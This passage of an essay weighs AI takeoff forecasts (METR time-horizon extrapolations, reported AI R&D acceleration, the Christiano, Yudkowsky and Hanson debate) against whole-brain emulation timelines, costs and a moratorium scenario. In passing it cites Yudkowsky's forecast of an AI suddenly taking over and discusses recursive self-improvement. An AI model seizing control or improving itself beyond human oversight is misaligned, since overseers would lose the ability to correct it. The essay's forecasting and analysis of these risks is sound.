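| A 40-year career | 11.5 | 3.5 years | 6.6 years |

These are extrapolations far beyond anything METR has tested, and they apply to tasks with checkable answers. If Naam is right about real work, the dates should be later. But even the slower column would count as a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale if AI with a career-length horizon were superintelligent. None of the dates in the table depend on a sudden jump in capability.

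AI is also beginning to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence from the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

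Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A doubling is well short of an intelligence explosion, but it fits a feedback loop that starts gradually, with people still doing part of the work.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, responded to evidence of this kind by moving its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, so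 an error about that laboratory would undermine much of the forecast.

The economy shows no sign yet of such a change. The United States grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast for a rich country but not unusual for a single quarter, and it partly reflects companies' spending on AI rather than work done by AI. Output per hour was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026).

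### Whose predictions fit better

Christiano was right that AI would improve along a fairly regular path and that weak versions would come well before strong ones. Someone who expected a program to go from below a child's ability to above Einstein's within weeks would have found the past few years very surprising.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points to a likely reason. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as clever as a person. But the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the progress depended on it. Developers have to buy chips and build data centres before they can take the next step, which is slower and easier for others to see than an insight someone has in private. The review credits Hanson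 with being right on this point and in predicting that AI projects would learn easily from one another. It credits Yudkowsky with correctly predicting that AI would come before emulations, which Hanson had thought slightly less likely than the reverse.

The growth figures fit Yudkowsky's prediction better than Christiano's. Christiano expected the world to be changing dramatically by the time the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly took over, partly because regulation and slow institutions would keep earlier AI from having much effect. The economy still looks ordinary even though AI is proving famous theorems, but the early years of Christiano's scenario would look like this too.

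We can't yet use his test, whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, to decide between them, and small differences in growth could change the result. Suppose world growth rises to 5 per cent in 2027, then 10, 25 and 50 per cent, and reaches 100 per cent in 2031. Output more than doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 4 per cent in 2027, then 6 and 10 per cent, and reaches 100 per cent in 2030, output grows by only a quarter in the four years before 2030, so the takeoff is fast. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, there may not be time for the four-year doubling to finish first.

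Smooth progress so far is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's most important claim. In 2021 he distinguished a stretch of steady improvement, which he called a slide, from an edge beyond which an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. He thought the edge was probably not far above human level and might be below it, but he made no firm prediction about how the slide would go. After a decade of regular progress, we would know that AI had not reached the edge yet, but we would know very little about how close it was.

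### What is left of emulation's advantage

AI built from scratch has arrived gradually, with many weaker versions that people could use, study and criticize, whereas emulation would probably have a sharp threshold. This reverses one part of the usual comparison. Some of the benefits that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected from a slow takeoff, such as the chance to do safety research on early versions of the real systems, already exist for language models, though researchers have less time to use them than a slow takeoff would give.

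Emulations are still limited to human-quality thinking, while AI built from scratch has already passed human experts in some areas. This difference matters more because AI's abilities are uneven. By the time AI matches people at the last few things they do better, it will probably be far ahead of them in mathematics, programming, knowledge and speed. The first AI able to do everything a person can do would then be superhuman from the start, even though it got there gradually. In that sense, Eth's worry that AI built from scratch might be much more capable than people when it arrives is still reasonable.

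A sufficiently accurate emulation would also have human motives. The record of AI progress doesn't change that argument, which was always more about safety than speed.

### If human-level AI comes first

People may never get to choose between the two technologies, although all of these comparisons treat them as alternatives. The 2026 memo that estimated how many chips an emulation needs also argues that emulation will almost certainly come after human-level AI. Its author expects such AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is in the late 2040s.

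AI could speed up the remaining research, but much of the work is physical and has to happen in order. The memo describes the main steps:

- Researchers grow human neurons in dishes to find out how synapses change with experience. The neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can test them.
- They scan and emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, to check that they are collecting the right information. Even an optimistic cycle of building and testing takes two months.
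- They divide a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block goes through four or five days of slicing, swelling, staining and imaging, most of which is waiting for chemical reactions.
- They image all the blocks. Doing this in a year takes around 16,000 microscopes, and doing it in three months takes four times as many.

If everything worked the first time, the process might take six months and cost around $10 billion in equipment. The author thinks it would more likely take over a year. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had missed an important molecule could not rescan the same person. Even a superintelligence might find no quicker method. Scanners that can image all the way through a living brain are far too coarse to show synapses, and the microscopes that come closest reach only about a millimetre deep.

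The delay matters because AI would keep improving in the meantime. At the rate METR currently measures, AI time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If an emulation project started on the day AI reached human level, AI would therefore be well beyond that level by the time the project finished. The emulation would start at human level, as expected, but behind the other machines instead of ahead of them.

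An emulation would also be much more expensive. According to the memo, a leading language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation working at human speed would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. Better software or distillation would lower that price, but the author doubts that a copy of a brain could ever catch up with a machine designed for the job. Evolution had to work with slow chemistry and limited space, and much of what a brain does is irrelevant to office work.

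If the memo is right, emulation can't slow the transition to superintelligence, because the transition will be under way or finished before the first emulation exists. There would be no second transition of the kind that worried Bostrom, but emulated people would arrive too late to help with the first.

The prediction would fail if AI progress stopped for a long time. AI's weakness in judgement could cause this, since developers don't have a good way to train what they can't check. But AI would have to stay below human level for about two decades to give emulation a chance on Schons's optimistic schedule, and longer on the less optimistic ones. With time horizons still growing faster each year, such a long delay looks unlikely without a deliberate decision to stop.

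### The exception for a moratorium

The memo describes one main case in which emulation could matter: a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI. If governments agreed that further development was too dangerous, they might use the time to build emulations of people they trusted and put them to work on safety. The author gives only about a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in this way and that countries would manage to coordinate on a moratorium.

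The moratorium would also have to last long enough. If it has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, the chance that it survives for m months is

(1 − h)^m

| Monthly risk of collapse | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 96% | 90% | 49% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 0.8% |
| 8% | 37% | 5% | practically never |

Building an emulation with help from human-level AI would realistically take at least about a year. A three-year moratorium would then leave the emulated researchers two years to work, or ten subjective years at five times human speed. If governments stopped AI before it was good enough to help, the project would need closer to twenty years. An earlier moratorium is safer in other ways, but it would have to last much longer before emulation could contribute anything.

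Spending money on emulation now would not help much with this problem. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months, since later AI would redo most of the work anyway. The gain is largest when the moratorium lasts about as long, on average, as the 12 months needed to build an emulation. Even then, the extra 0.3 months raises the chance of finishing in time by only

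0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Enforcement would also be awkward. Limits on AI would probably include limits on large collections of chips, but each emulation needs about 20,000 chips, and somebody could use the same ones to train or run a forbidden AI model. Governments would have to let a few data centres keep operating and give inspectors a reliable way to tell whether the chips were being used for emulations or for AI.
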